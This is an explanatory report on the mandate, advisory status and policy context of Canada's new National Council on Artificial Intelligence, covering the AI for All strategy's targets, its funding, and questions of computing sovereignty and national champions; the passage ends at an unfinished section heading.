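# The Mandate and Advisory Status of Canada's National Council on Artificial Intelligence

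## Canada's AI strategy and the creation of the council

The Prime Minister's National Council on Artificial Intelligence is a Canadian advisory body that Prime Minister Mark Carney launched on 2 October 2026. It has twelve members, plus one who sits ex officio (because of another office he holds). In its announcement that day, *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), the Prime Minister's Office said the council's purpose is "to provide independent, practical advice on Canada's AI transformation".

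The members come from research, business, investment and public life. The best known abroad is probably Yoshua Bengio, a Montréal computer scientist and Turing Award winner. Patrick Pichette is the ex officio member. The October release does not identify the office that gives him the seat, but it is probably chief executive of the government's new Digital Transformation Agency, a post he had recently taken, according to BetaKit's *Federal government launches new national AI council* (2026).

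The council's main subject is AI for All, the national AI strategy that Carney had launched four months earlier, on 4 June 2026.

### Who does what in Ottawa

Canada has a parliamentary government led by the Prime Minister, who chooses the ministers. Together they form Cabinet, which decides government policy collectively. Most ministers also head a department, whose permanent public servants advise them, draft bills and run programmes. Under the convention of ministerial responsibility, each minister answers to Parliament for their department's decisions and conduct. Parliament must also approve new laws and new spending.

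Two offices work directly for the Prime Minister. The Prime Minister's Office (PMO) consists of his political staff, who advise him and speak for him. The Privy Council Office (PCO) is a non-partisan public service department that supports him and Cabinet, and much of its work is coordinating other departments. The PMO speaks publicly about the council, while a small team in the PCO supports the council's work. Neither role takes any decision away from ministers. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's October release, "responsible ministers and departments will remain accountable for policy decisions and implementation".

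Responsibility for AI runs across several portfolios. Evan Solomon, the Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation, led the work on the strategy. He was still in office on 3 November 2026, when Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) published *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada's international AI partnerships* (2026). ISED publishes the strategy, and its officials briefed reporters on it in June. According to a Canadian Press report, rdnewsNOW's *National artificial intelligence strategy to be released next week, Carney says* (2026), Solomon was bringing forward a bill on privacy in the private sector, while Marc Miller, the culture minister, led on online harms, possibly including chatbots. The Department of Finance is responsible for finding ways to steer investors' gains into Canadian AI start-ups. Mélanie Joly, the Minister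 of Industry, and Patty Hajdu, the Minister of Jobs and Families, spoke in support of the strategy at its launch.

### A strategy five months late

Solomon had first promised the strategy for the end of 2025. That autumn, the government ran a 30-day public consultation, which drew more than 11,000 submissions, and took advice from a temporary 28-member AI Strategy Task Force. The strategy was then delayed. According to rdnewsNOW, the government had at first signalled an approach centred on adoption, but public debate had since turned towards safety and social effects. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, said the ground had "shifted somewhat under the government's feet". One cause of the shift was a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The attacker, who killed eight people, had earlier exchanged disturbing messages with OpenAI's ChatGPT.

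Arvind Gupta, a computer scientist who sat on the task force, suspected that this change of mood contributed to the delay, according to *AI strategy includes few measures to head off harms, critics warn* (Osman, 2026). In May, Solomon attributed the delay to AI's changing impact and his continuing consultations with labour leaders, environmentalists and young people.

### What AI for All sets out to do

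The finished document, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, aims for trust, opportunity and sovereignty. It argues that Canadians will benefit from AI only if they use it, and will use it only if they trust it. It cites a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne that ranked Canada 44th of 47 countries on AI training and literacy and 42nd on trust in AI systems, and it notes that only 24% of Canadians report having had any AI training. The government treats low literacy and low trust as the "binding constraints" on wider use. The strategy also pursues opportunity and sovereignty because adoption alone would not keep the jobs, profits and control in Canada.

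The strategy has six "pillars", two for each aim. The trust pillars cover legal and technical protections, and alliances with like-minded countries. The opportunity pillars cover skills training and help for businesses and public services to adopt AI. The sovereignty pillars cover computing power, data and researchers based in Canada, and the growth of Canadian AI companies, which the government calls "champions". The rule for sovereignty is "build-partner-buy", meaning that Canada should build key capabilities domestically whenever possible, and otherwise work with trusted allies or buy what the market already offers.

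The headline targets need some care, since ministers, officials and reporters have stated them in different ways.

The strategy aims to raise business adoption of AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. The 12% comes from Statistics Canada and covers businesses that used AI to produce goods or services between mid-2024 and mid-2025. The strategy also cites 14.5%, the share planning to do so by mid-2026, but CP24's *PM Carney government's AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details* reported this as current use. Carney's launch speech made the intended increase sound larger, from "1 in 10 to nearly two thirds". The baseline counts firms that use AI in production, whereas the target counts firms that have "adopted AI tools", which could include many more. Hemmadi and Osman (2026), in *Canada's new AI strategy sets lofty goals for adoption and growth*, cite a report by the Business Development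 Bank of Canada, a federal lender, which found that 30% of small and medium-sized firms already use generative tools. That is half the 2034 target, while the Statistics Canada figure is a fifth of it.

The growth target is less clear. In the strategy, the government aims to support "a 3 percent increase in GDP, representing nearly $200 billion in GDP gains", but gives no deadline. (All sums here are in Canadian dollars.) The Prime Minister's June release refers to $200 billion of additional growth, but the phrase "over the next five years" follows the jobs target and may or may not also apply to growth. Hemmadi and Osman took the figure as a cumulative total by 2031, and a senior official told reporters that most of the strategy's outcomes should arrive by that year. The $200 billion is probably a total over several years, although the government does not say so in the strategy. If it were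 3% of a single year's GDP, that GDP would have to be about $6.7 trillion, and Canada's is a little over $3 trillion.

The strategy's list of outcomes includes "up to 250,000 new jobs" by 2031 through AI adoption, but a later chapter gives the figure as "over 250,000". The government also promises up to 90,000 jobs and work placements for young people by 2031, half of them through existing student placement and summer job programmes. None of these is a net figure. In January 2026, Signal49 Research, formerly the Conference Board of Canada, had projected that AI and automation could at first eliminate 550,000 jobs by 2030. According to CP24, officials told reporters that they neither disputed nor endorsed that projection, and that they had modelled the jobs that a "high adoption scenario" would create.

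### The money

Press accounts of the strategy's cost range from $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion. The strategy lists its funding item by item and gives no total. In a Canadian Press report republished by FIPA, a privacy and freedom-of-information group in British Columbia, a government spokesperson put new and expanded funding at $2.3 billion. iPhone in Canada's *Behind Ottawa's New $2.9 Billion AI Bet* (2026) put new spending at $2.86 billion and total spending at $6.6 billion. Adding up items in the strategy reproduces all three figures.

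| Item in the strategy | $ million |
|---|---|
| Compute Access Fund (helps smaller firms pay for computing power) | 700 |
| Canadian Tech Growth Fund (investment in AI companies, at times for a federal ownership stake) | 500 |
| Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative (adoption and commercialization) | 500 |
| AI Missions Program, first mission (health) | 200 |
| Commercialization at the three national AI institutes | 130 |
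| Health Sector Data Space | 100 |
| VITAL, a hospital data platform | 100 |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | 50 |
| Creative Technology Program | 50 |
| **Subtotal** | **2,330** |
| LIFT (financing for smaller firms) and CanCode (digital skills for schoolchildren), which Ottawa had announced in April 2026 | 530 |
| **Subtotal** | **2,860** |
| Earlier commitments on computing capacity (about 2,000) and venture capital (1,750) | 3,750 |
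| **Total** | **6,610** |

The match suggests that the disagreement is almost entirely about which funding counts as new. In June, Carney spoke of "nearly $350 million" to expand the AI institutes (Prime Minister of Canada, *Prime Minister Carney launches Canada's new national artificial intelligence strategy*), but the strategy shows only $130 million for them. The rest may pay for the planned increase in federally funded research chairs from 130 to nearly 200, for which the strategy gives no cost. If that money is also new, $2.3 billion is an undercount.

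Much of the funding goes through existing programmes. The strategy added $500 million to the Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative, which already had $200 million. The Compute Access Fund, which helps firms buy processing power, had awarded only $66 million of its original $300 million, to 44 companies, when the government gave it another $700 million. Hemmadi and Osman nevertheless described the fund as oversubscribed. The Canadian Press found no new money in the strategy for building computing infrastructure, only about $2 billion from earlier announcements.

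### How the strategy was received

Industry responses were mostly polite, and some were warm. OpenAI and Mozilla praised the plan, and Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Toronto AI company Cohere, called it "broadly great" to see steps under way. Josh Tabish of Chamber of Progress, a technology lobby group, liked that the strategy was "driven by pragmatism, not panic" and thought good rules would take time.

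The most common complaint was that the strategy contained too little detail to judge. The Canadian Press, in CFJC Today's *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy* (2026), described a high-level document "light on timelines and details". Melissa Lantsman, deputy leader of the Conservatives, the main opposition party, said the promised safety and security were "nowhere to be found". Don Davies, parliamentary leader of the left-wing New Democratic Party, called the strategy reckless and inadequate, and the party's leader, Avi Lewis, wanted a regulatory framework before any rush to adopt AI. Global News reported that ISED officials did not answer when asked repeatedly how many jobs AI adoption would eliminate. People with no partisan stake also wanted more detail. Melissa Robertson of the Chartered Professional Accountants of Canada said, in CFJC Today's *Quick Quotes* (2026),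 that businesses and workers would want "greater clarity on what comes next".

Taylor Owen of McGill University, who had sat on the government's own task force, made a more precise criticism. He told Osman that in its detail this was "an AI adoption strategy", because the government could specify its computing plans almost to the dollar but had nothing comparable on protections. He is largely right. The strategy sets dates for adoption (2034), for jobs and a public supercomputer (2031) and for 850 megawatts of new data-centre capacity (2030). The chapter on protecting Canadians promises a modern privacy law, online safety laws, labels for AI-generated content and a certification scheme for trustworthy products, but it gives no dates for them and does not explain enforcement. The chapter's only new funding is $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, about 2% of the strategy's new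 money. The criticism that the strategy is "light on timelines" therefore fits this first pillar better than the strategy as a whole.

Ministers answered that legislation would fill the gap. Carney promised a bill on children's online safety within weeks. A privacy bill had no date in June, but AI Governance Tracker's *Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada* has since listed the first reading (formal introduction) of Bill C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act.

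### From an unfinished plan to a new council

Some of the strategy's vagueness was deliberate. The government wrote that AI moves faster than any strategy can anticipate, committed to "continue to review and update this plan", and explicitly left several choices for later. Health is the first of the AI "missions", and the government will decide the sectors, targets and order of the rest as the work proceeds. Officials said that details of the Canadian Tech Growth Fund would follow in the coming months. In June, the certification scheme had a name and a purpose but no published criteria.

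The council is to advise on the "evolution" of AI for All, and Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada likewise says the council will help inform the strategy's "continued evolution". The government has therefore openly tied the council to the revision of the strategy. It has not said that the criticism in June led to the council. The reason given in the October release is that AI now touches so many sectors that governing it well takes a wider range of expertise. The connection with the June criticism is an inference. The strategy has fixed targets but leaves many of the means undecided, so ministers might want outside advice on those choices, and the public argument over protections gives them a reason to be seen seeking it.

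The council would have had little time to advise on some of those choices, such as the basic design of the strategy's national AI literacy training. By mid-November 2026, six weeks after the launch, Solomon was saying that the training would go live in December. BetaKit's *Minister says Canada's national AI literacy training will go live next month* (2026) described it as a 90-minute programme for all Canadians.

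## What the council is asked to do

The published mandate consists of a few paragraphs and some "quick facts" in the news release of 2 October, the French version of that release, and a briefer description on an ISED web page. None of these is a legal text, and the drafters may have weighed each word less closely than a reader now has to.

### The subjects of its advice

In the English release, the Prime Minister of Canada asks the council to "advise on the evolution of the government's AI for All strategy" and gives three examples: accelerating adoption, fostering "national champions" (domestic companies that the government favours so that they can grow and compete abroad) and building "sovereign AI infrastructure" (computing, cloud and data facilities under Canadian control). The word "including" introduces the examples, so the council can advise on other parts of the strategy too. But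 each example sets a direction. The PMO wrote "accelerating adoption" rather than "the pace of adoption", so the council is asked how to get more AI into use, not whether more is better.

A separate sentence covers the public interest. It asks the members for advice on AI safety, on the protection of democracy and on how everyone in Canada can share in the gains from AI. This sentence does not mention AI for All, so read literally, it would let the council raise a danger that the strategy never discusses. The split is a little odd, because the strategy's first pillar is about protecting Canadians and democracy. The drafters may only have wanted shorter sentences, or the PMO may think of AI for All mainly as a plan for adoption, which was Taylor Owen's complaint about the strategy in June.

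The quick facts at the end of the release add a longer list: economic competitiveness, AI adoption, government transformation (changing how departments work), talent, research and sovereign infrastructure. The wording also changes here, to say that the council's work "will help support" prosperity, opportunity and sovereignty in these areas. They may therefore be areas that the PMO expects to benefit from the work, more than subjects it has assigned to the council.

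According to the next quick fact, which is clearer, the council will advise on "cross-cutting issues affecting the implementation and evolution" of the strategy. "Implementation" widens the mandate considerably, to include how departments are carrying out the strategy as well as what it should become. Dino (2026), in *Prime Minister launches national council to advise government on AI transformation*, read it that way, describing advice on both "implementing and evolving" AI for All. "Cross-cutting" limits this to problems that affect several departments or programmes. A fault in a single programme might fall outside this quick fact, although the council could probably still raise it under "evolution".

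The list of subjects leaves out alliances with like-minded countries, which are part of the strategy's six pillars. It covers training for the general public, also in the pillars, only under "talent". In the strategy, that term mostly means AI specialists, even though the government regards low AI literacy as one of the main obstacles to wider use. The listed subjects are only examples, so the council could take up either topic, but nobody has specifically asked it to.

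ISED's description closely follows the release and gives the same three examples, but it refers to advice on the strategy's "goals" rather than its "evolution".

### The French version

The PMO published the release in French at the same time, as Premier ministre du Canada's *Le premier ministre Carney lance le nouveau Conseil national sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2026). Most of it matches the English. These phrases do not quite:

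| English | French | The French, literally |
|---|---|---|
| "advise on the evolution" | « formulera des recommandations quant à l'évolution » | will make recommendations on the evolution |
| "including accelerating adoption" | « notamment pour accélérer l'adoption de l'IA » | in particular to accelerate the adoption of AI |
| "Its members will advise" | « Il formulera également des recommandations » | It (the council) will also make recommendations |
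| "helping to generate new ideas" | « proposer des idées » | propose ideas |
| "fostering national champions" | « soutenir les champions nationaux » | support the national champions |

Under the English wording, almost any exchange of views could count as advising. A recommendation is more definite because the government can accept or refuse it, and others can later ask what happened to it. The French wording also makes the council, rather than its individual members, responsible for advice on safety and democracy. Under the English wording, Yoshua Bengio could meet the mandate on safety by advising on his own. The French suggests a common position, or at least advice given in the council's name.

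These are probably a translator's choices, and there is no sign that the government intended two different mandates. The paragraph of the French release that announces the council uses the ordinary word for advice, *conseils*. Still, where the English is vague, the French is some evidence that the government had in mind a body that recommends and proposes but leaves decisions to others.

### Advising, convening, connecting, generating

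The most common verb in the mandate is "advise", which means only giving an opinion on what someone else should do. In his statement in the release, Carney paired it with "inform", which requires less, since the council could inform ministers about what the newest AI systems can do without recommending anything.

According to the release, the council itself "will convene" leading Canadian thinkers, builders, researchers, entrepreneurs, investors and public servants, along with international experts, to advise on current challenges. This could describe the thirteen members, who include researchers, entrepreneurs and investors, or it could mean that the members will invite other people to meetings. The second reading fits better because the release lists public servants in the plural, and Patrick Pichette seems to be the only member who currently runs part of the public service. The French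 version also uses "participants" for those who will attend, just before it lists the "membres".

If so, the council has some say over whom the government hears from. The list of people to convene does not include trade unions, Indigenous governments or community groups. AI by All's open letter from October 2026, *Canada’s National AI Council Must Include Civil Society*, found no clearly designated civil society representative among the council's members. The council could invite such groups without changing its membership, but that would not meet the letter's demands for permanent representation and a separate process for Indigenous peoples. The letter also rejects "consultation after major decisions have already been shaped".

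According to the quick facts, the council is also meant to connect public bodies with private ones and spot chances for "coordinated action in support of AI for All". This is closer to brokering than to advising. For example, the council could fulfill this role by introducing a hospital network to a Canadian AI company, even if it never wrote a recommendation. On ISED's page, the council brings stakeholders together only in order to advise.

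The council's most ambitious task is helping to "generate" ideas, partnerships, "AI-focused missions" and initiatives. It can produce ideas by itself, but a partnership needs willing partners, and a mission, which in the strategy means a large project for the public good, needs public money. Only the first mission, on health, is settled, but the government has named four more priority sectors: energy and natural resources, transportation, agriculture, and manufacturing and robotics. The council could propose a mission in agriculture, for example, but on the published wording it could not create or fund one. The English phrase "helping to" implies this limit, and the French verb "proposer" ("to propose") makes it clearer.

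### Who receives the advice

The Prime Minister said in his statement that the council would "inform and advise the government", although its name suggests that it advises him. The sentences that list the council's subjects do not specify who receives its advice. Neither does ISED's page, which describes the new council as a complement to the department's own work.

The council's announced working arrangements place it closer to Carney than to any other minister. Its supporting team sits in his department, the PCO, and he will help set the agenda, according to a PMO statement in BNN Bloomberg's *Prime Minister Mark Carney to take 'active role' in new AI advisory* (2026). L'Écho de Laval's *Le premier ministre jouera un «rôle actif» au sein du nouveau conseil* (2026) reports that a PMO spokesperson contrasted the council with the older one at ISED, which concentrates more on technical advice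 for the minister. Advice will probably go to the Prime Minister first, through the PCO, and then to the ministers it concerns, but this is an inference, because the stated recipient is the government as a whole. Nothing published requires anyone to pass advice on to Evan Solomon, the AI minister, or to Parliament.

The lack of a named recipient matters most when advice is unwelcome. If the council addressed a recommendation on chatbots to "the government", the ministers for AI and for culture could each treat it as the other's responsibility. The open letter's organizers seem to have had a similar difficulty, since they wrote to Carney, Solomon and Industry Minister Mélanie Joly, as well as to the council's members, in care of the PCO.

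### What the government has not published

A body like this normally has terms of reference, a document that sets out its tasks, membership, reporting and procedures. As of early December 2026, two months after the launch, none had appeared in news coverage or on the government's pages about the council. There was also no public evidence of a first meeting, a report or any other output.

An order in council, a formal decision that the Governor General makes on Cabinet's advice, might settle some of the open questions. Governments use these orders for many appointments. No news report up to early December mentions one for the council, but one may exist, because orders go into a separate database and the press ignores most of them. In the October release, Carney "is pleased to announce" the members, but the release does not mention who appointed them or by what instrument.

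ISED's *Terms of Reference of the Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence* sets out rules for the older council on most of the points that are still unsettled for the new one.

| | Older council at ISED | New council, as of early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Co-chairs, whom the minister appoints from among the members | No chair named |
| Length of appointment | Two years, renewable for two more; ex officio members stay while they hold their other job | Not stated |
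| Pay | None; individual members are volunteers | Not stated |
| Budget and staff | No budget stated; ISED acts as secretariat | No budget stated; a "small team" in the PCO |
| Meetings | Four to six a year, or as required, by videoconference | No schedule |
| Duty to report | None; the council may "occasionally" contribute to reports on request | None stated |
| Publication | Both the council and ISED must approve a report first; summaries of meetings "could be published" | Not stated |
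| Government's duty to reply | None | None stated |

Under the older council's rules, ISED can block a report, and nobody has to respond to one. Judging by that council, the lack of a duty to reply to the new council is consistent with Canadian practice. However, ISED does publish summaries of the older council's discussions. *Meeting summaries* goes back to November 2021 and includes a videoconference on 25 June 2025. As of 7 November 2026, ISED's page about the advisory bodies listed terms of reference and past meetings for the older council but not for the new one.

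France has gone a little further. According to the French AI and Digital Council's *The AI and Digital Council*, the council meets at least three times a year, adopts its own rules of procedure and draws up an annual work programme. It also sends a yearly activity report to the President, the Prime Minister and the minister responsible for AI.

Two months is a short time, and the government may not have finished the paperwork. The members may also have met in private. But another new federal council, on AI and work, held its first meeting on 5 October, and La Presse Canadienne, the French-language arm of The Canadian Press, reported it the same day. A meeting of the better-known National Council on Artificial Intelligence would probably have been reported too if the government had announced it.

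The gap concerning publication of the council's advice seems the most serious. The council can still do useful work without a chair or a schedule, and a Prime Minister who wants its advice can ask for it. But if the advice stays private, nobody outside government can tell whether ministers followed it, or whether it was as "independent" and "timely" as the release promises. The government has also not published any confidentiality rules, so it is unclear whether members may describe their advice in public.

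### Two tests of the mandate's scope

Would the council's mandate allow it to advise slowing AI adoption, for example by recommending that lenders stop letting AI decide loan applications until someone has tested the systems for errors?

To recommend a pause in the use of AI in lending, the council could rely on the sentence about making AI safer and on Carney's statement that it will advise on "how to manage the risks". The clause on adoption would not support a pause, because it is about acceleration, and the French version, with its recommendations "pour accélérer", is if anything more one-sided. But the council could also draw on the strategy itself, in which Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada lists lending, with hiring, health care and public services, among the areas where AI will make consequential decisions about people, and argues that citizens will not adopt technology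 they consider dangerous. By that reasoning, a pause in lending could be the quickest way to wide use. It would not necessarily conflict with the target of 60% business adoption by 2034, because that target covers the whole economy.

The text fairly clearly permits this advice, though it would conflict with the tone of the strategy, in which trust is "not a brake on innovation" and a country that protects its people can move "faster, not slower". Health would be a harder case than lending because the government has already committed $200 million to its first AI mission there. Advice to delay part of that mission would still concern the strategy's "implementation", which the quick facts expressly include.

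The wording is less clear about whether the council could advise the government to abandon the 60% target altogether. "Evolution" suggests gradual change in something that survives, and other phrases, such as "coordinated action in support of AI for All", present the council as a supporter of the plan. ISED's phrase, advice on the strategy's "goals", could allow the council to question the goals themselves. But the examples that follow it are accelerating adoption, fostering champions and building infrastructure, so it more naturally means advice on how to reach the goals. BetaKit similarly understood the council's job as helping to guide how the strategy achieves its goals.

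The strategy itself offers better support. In it, the government describes the six pillars as an "enduring foundation" whose implementation must adapt as the world changes, and makes "a commitment to dynamism" part of the plan. The 60% figure appears in a list of outcomes, not among the pillars, and the government could drop it and still pursue adoption. Advice to drop it therefore fits within "evolution", whereas advice to abandon adoption as an aim probably would not. The council would have an even stronger case if it proposed a replacement. The current target and its baseline measure different kinds of AI use, and a council of economists, investors and computer scientists could reasonably recommend a target that measures the same kind of use as its baseline.

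In either case, the government could carry on as before without giving a reason. Unless the government or a council member made the advice public, nobody else would know that the council had objected.

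## The decisions its advice bears on: domestic capacity, public services and risk

Ministers had made many of the main decisions about AI before Carney named the council, and they made several more in the next two months. The council's advice can still affect what the government builds and buys, how far departments rely on AI, and which safeguards come first, but it has more scope in some of these areas than in others. The government has set targets and committed money for computing power without fully settling what makes a data centre Canadian. It has also made many promises about safety but has settled very little.

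### Computing power

AI systems run on specialised chips in data centres, and the industry measures a data centre's capacity by the electrical power it can draw, in megawatts (MW). Canada has about 300 MW of capacity for AI, according to a Boston Consulting Group report cited in BetaKit's *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government's 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (2026). In the strategy, the government estimates that commercial users will need 5,500 MW by 2030, about eighteen times the current capacity. It expects the largest cloud companies to supply much of that, but it also wants a Canadian alternative.

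| | MW |
|---|---|
| AI data-centre capacity available in Canada, late 2026 | 300 |
| Access for Canadian AI companies, promised in Budget 2026 | 500 |
| Proposals from the government's prospective partners, by 2030 | 850 |
| Bell's planned data centre in Saskatchewan | 1,200 |
| Possible later size of the partners' projects | 2,300 |
| Estimated commercial need by 2030 | 5,500 |

In June, the government was still finalizing agreements with the companies that had proposed the 850 MW, so this capacity was not yet certain. It may also overlap with the 500 MW. Even if the two are separate, they total about a quarter of the estimated need.

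The government has also promised a "world-leading" public supercomputer by 2031 for researchers and smaller firms. The strategy does not specify a site, supplier or price. Much of the money for computing predates Carney's government. His first budget included $925.6 million for sovereign AI infrastructure, but $800 million of it came from funds the government had already allocated (The Canadian Press, *Carney has sketched the broad strokes of an AI policy*, paNOW, 2025).

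Evan Solomon, the AI minister, makes many of the decisions about individual projects. Under the 2025 budget, he is to find promising infrastructure projects and sign agreements with them, according to Unpublished's *Carney's budget reveals $925.6 million plan to support 'sovereign public AI infrastructure'* (2025). The government also planned to let the Canada Infrastructure Bank, a federal corporation that finances public works, invest in such projects.

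The council's advice could probably do most good on the newest commitment. In the budget of 5 November 2026, the government promised to help Canadian AI companies get access to 500 MW through "backstops and offtake agreements". In an offtake agreement, a customer commits to buying a facility's output before the facility is built. With a backstop, the government promises to pay if the customer cannot. Builders need such commitments to borrow money. Demand is so strong that they can choose their customers, and many prefer an established foreign company to a young Canadian one with little cash. Sean Mullin, a former economic adviser to the Prime Minister who helped design the earlier $2 billion compute programme, told BetaKit that the measure seemed aimed at this "chicken-and-egg" problem. The government seems likely to pool many small buyers and guarantee their combined purchases.

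In early November the government was still working out the design. It has to decide which start-ups can join a pool, how long the guarantee lasts, and who pays if the computing power goes unused. Mullin thought 500 MW a reasonable target, though he noted that builders' plans assume a huge increase in demand for AI. If that assumption is wrong, the guarantees will cost the public most when computing power has become cheap. The investors on the council should be able to give useful advice on that risk.

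### Location, ownership and legal control

The word "sovereign" can mean that data stays in Canada, that a Canadian company owns the equipment, or that Canadian law governs who may see the data and whether the service keeps running. A data centre can meet the first condition and fail the other two.

In the strategy, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada sets a demanding standard for infrastructure, mainly concerning legal control. Infrastructure must operate "under Canadian control and Canadian law" and must not depend on platforms that a foreign government could restrict or withdraw.

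The American company CoreWeave built a data centre in Cambridge, Ontario, and the federal government gave the Toronto AI company Cohere $240 million to buy computing power there, according to Shannon (2026), in *Canada's AI data centre push isn't about sovereignty*, a blog post highly critical of federal policy. In an August 2025 presentation cited by Shannon, ISED marked the project as part of the AI Compute Challenge, a federal programme meant to secure data centres that "uphold data sovereignty".

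Suppose a Canadian hospital ran patient records through Cohere's software at this site. The records would stay in Ontario, the hospital would be dealing with a Canadian company, and Canadian privacy law would apply. But CoreWeave would still have to obey American law, including the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American authorities with a warrant or similar order make a company hand over data it controls, wherever the servers are. The hospital could encrypt its stored records, but the software normally has to decrypt them to use them. The American government could also, in principle, order CoreWeave to stop serving a customer. Although the machines would still be in Ontario, it would be hard to run them without their owner's cooperation.

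Canadian ownership does not fully solve the problem. Shannon says the CLOUD Act reaches any company with operations in the United States, which would include many successful Canadian companies.

| | Data in Canada | Canadian-owned operator | Exposed to American orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave's centre in Cambridge | Yes | No | Yes |
| Canadian-owned centre whose operator also does business in the United States | Yes | Yes | Probably |
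| Canadian-owned centre whose operator has no American business | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| American company's centre in the United States | No | No | Yes |

An internal document suggests that ISED accepted CoreWeave, an American partner, because its deal with the chip company Nvidia gave it "first access" to the newest hardware. That is a serious advantage for a company trying to keep up with much larger foreign rivals. The documents suggest that officials put good chips ahead of Canadian ownership in one early case, which is not enough to support Shannon's conclusion that the data-centre push is not about sovereignty at all.

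The government has since moved towards favouring Canadian-owned providers. On 26 November 2026, Solomon announced that the Compute Access Fund would cover up to 80% of eligible costs from a Canadian-owned provider and up to 50% from any other, according to BetaKit's *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs* (2026). He said he wanted to create demand for infrastructure "owned, operated, and governed in Canada". The news site The Logic presented the new rules as a definition of sovereign AI in McIntyre's *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI* (2026). CoreWeave's centre would presumably qualify for only the lower rate.

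Under the new rates, if a firm needs computing power that costs $1 million from an American provider, the fund pays up to $500,000 and the firm pays the rest. A Canadian-owned provider could charge up to $2.5 million for the same service without leaving the firm worse off, but the public would then pay $2 million. At the fund's earlier rate of 67% for Canadian providers, the firm would have broken even at about $1.5 million. Actual price gaps may be much smaller, but the government has decided to pay more for Canadian ownership than before.

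It may not have decided to do so everywhere. Two weeks before the announcement, Osborne (2026), of the Canadian Shield Institute, a think tank, complained in *Did the budget forget the internet… again?* that the budget did not clearly define "sovereign AI compute". She also thought Canada had a poor record of keeping the dominant American providers out of capacity that it called sovereign. The fund's rules address her complaint for one programme. The council could recommend the same definition for the 500 MW of guarantees, the supercomputer and the government's own cloud services, or argue for a stricter one based on which country's courts can give the operator orders. It could also advise on the rest of the fund's $1 billion. By late November the government had committed just over $118 million of it, to 89 companies, and was inviting proposals from health and life sciences.

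### Electricity and chips

More than 83% of Canada's electricity comes from renewable and other low-emission sources, according to the strategy, and the cold climate makes cooling cheaper. But the government accepts that the power available for large AI projects is limited today. It expects Canada to need twice as much electricity infrastructure by 2050, about twenty years after the data centres are supposed to be running. According to Osborne, it is putting $50 billion into upgrading the grid.

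Ottawa has only partial control over the power supply for data centres, because provinces regulate electricity and own many of the utilities. So far, the federal government has obtained a promise from industry. In September 2026, 23 signatories, including Anthropic, Bell, Cohere, Google and Meta, endorsed principles under which their data centres would not raise power prices or waste water, according to *AI giants sign federal pledge that Canadian data centres will bring benefits* (Hemmadi, 2026). The principles also call for local benefits and "strategic value", as *Canada sets framework for responsible data centre development* (Kervin, 2026) reports.

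These principles do not settle which project should get electricity first when there is not enough for all of them. A large foreign-owned data centre might bring more investment than a public supercomputer but do less for Canadian researchers. A factory might employ more people than either. The council could help ministers decide which data centres deserve federal support, but the provinces would still decide who gets connected to the grid.

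Canada has fewer choices about chips, because factories abroad make nearly all the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most AI work. The government does not claim that it can change this soon. It plans to strengthen chip design and spin off a federal centre that makes photonic chips, which use light to carry information, but those will not replace GPUs. Even a Canadian-owned data centre will therefore depend on foreign hardware. Shannon adds that Nvidia's chips rely on CUDA, the company's own programming system, so switching suppliers means changing software too. In Hislop (2026), *Carney names AI council to advance Canada’s AI strategy*, the Trent University researcher Anne Pasek argues that building on Canadian soil does not by itself give Canada control, and puts more weight on diversification. That seems the more realistic aim for chips. The government could, for example, make sure that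 its supercomputer can use processors from more than one company, and deciding this before ordering the machine would be much cheaper.

### Backing national champions

The government's first argument for champions is that nearly 70% of start-ups led by Canadians end up with their headquarters abroad, according to the strategy. Canada ranked fifth in the world for AI venture capital investment in 2025, with $3.1 billion, but the money went into a small number of deals. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada points to France, Japan and the United States as countries that take ownership stakes in leading technology companies, and argues that Canada should do the same.

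The main tool is the $500 million Canadian Tech Growth Fund. The strategy also allows the government to use the Canada Strong Fund, a sovereign wealth fund, where appropriate. The Government of Canada (2026) announced in its spring economic update that this fund would start with $25 billion, though AI companies will have to compete for the money with many other kinds of project.

The government has good arguments on its side. A promising firm that cannot raise money at home may move abroad or sell itself to a foreign buyer, and Canada then loses the jobs, the taxes and often the founders. Public ownership would also give taxpayers a share of any gains. The security argument concerns foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other AI products depend. If a government department relies on a foreign model for sensitive work, the supplier or the supplier's government has leverage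 over the department. Cohere, which specializes in systems for businesses and governments, is the obvious Canadian alternative.

But the government would have to choose companies at least as well as private investors do, or have a good reason to accept lower returns. Its $500 million is about a sixth of what venture investors put into Canadian AI in 2025. Spreading the money widely would give each company too little to change its prospects, while concentrating it would make the results depend on a few firms. Some of the money can also go to foreign suppliers, as when Cohere spent its federal funding with CoreWeave. Smaller companies might also find it harder to get computing power, which is so scarce that Ali Asaria of the start-up Transformer Lab told BetaKit that "almost nobody has capacity available at any price". If a favoured company reserves a large block of it, less is left for its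 rivals.

Ownership would also give the government a conflict of interest. It could be a company's shareholder and customer while a federal institute evaluated the same company's models for safety. A bad evaluation would reduce the value of the government's own investment.

The security argument seems stronger than the growth argument, but it applies to few companies. A second supplier of models for defence or tax records may be worth having even if it never makes much money, which isn't true of most AI start-ups. Even for models, the strategy includes another option, open-source AI. A department can run an open model on its own servers, and no foreign company can take that copy back. But many of the best open models also come from abroad, and their developers could stop releasing new ones.

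Advice is therefore most useful on which companies to back and on what terms. For example, the government could require a company to keep its headquarters and patents in Canada, and could decide in advance when to sell its stake. It has already largely decided how to steer investors' gains into Canadian AI start-ups. In the November budget, a month after the council's launch, it announced a tax incentive modelled on an American one for investors in small companies.

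### Digital Transformation Canada

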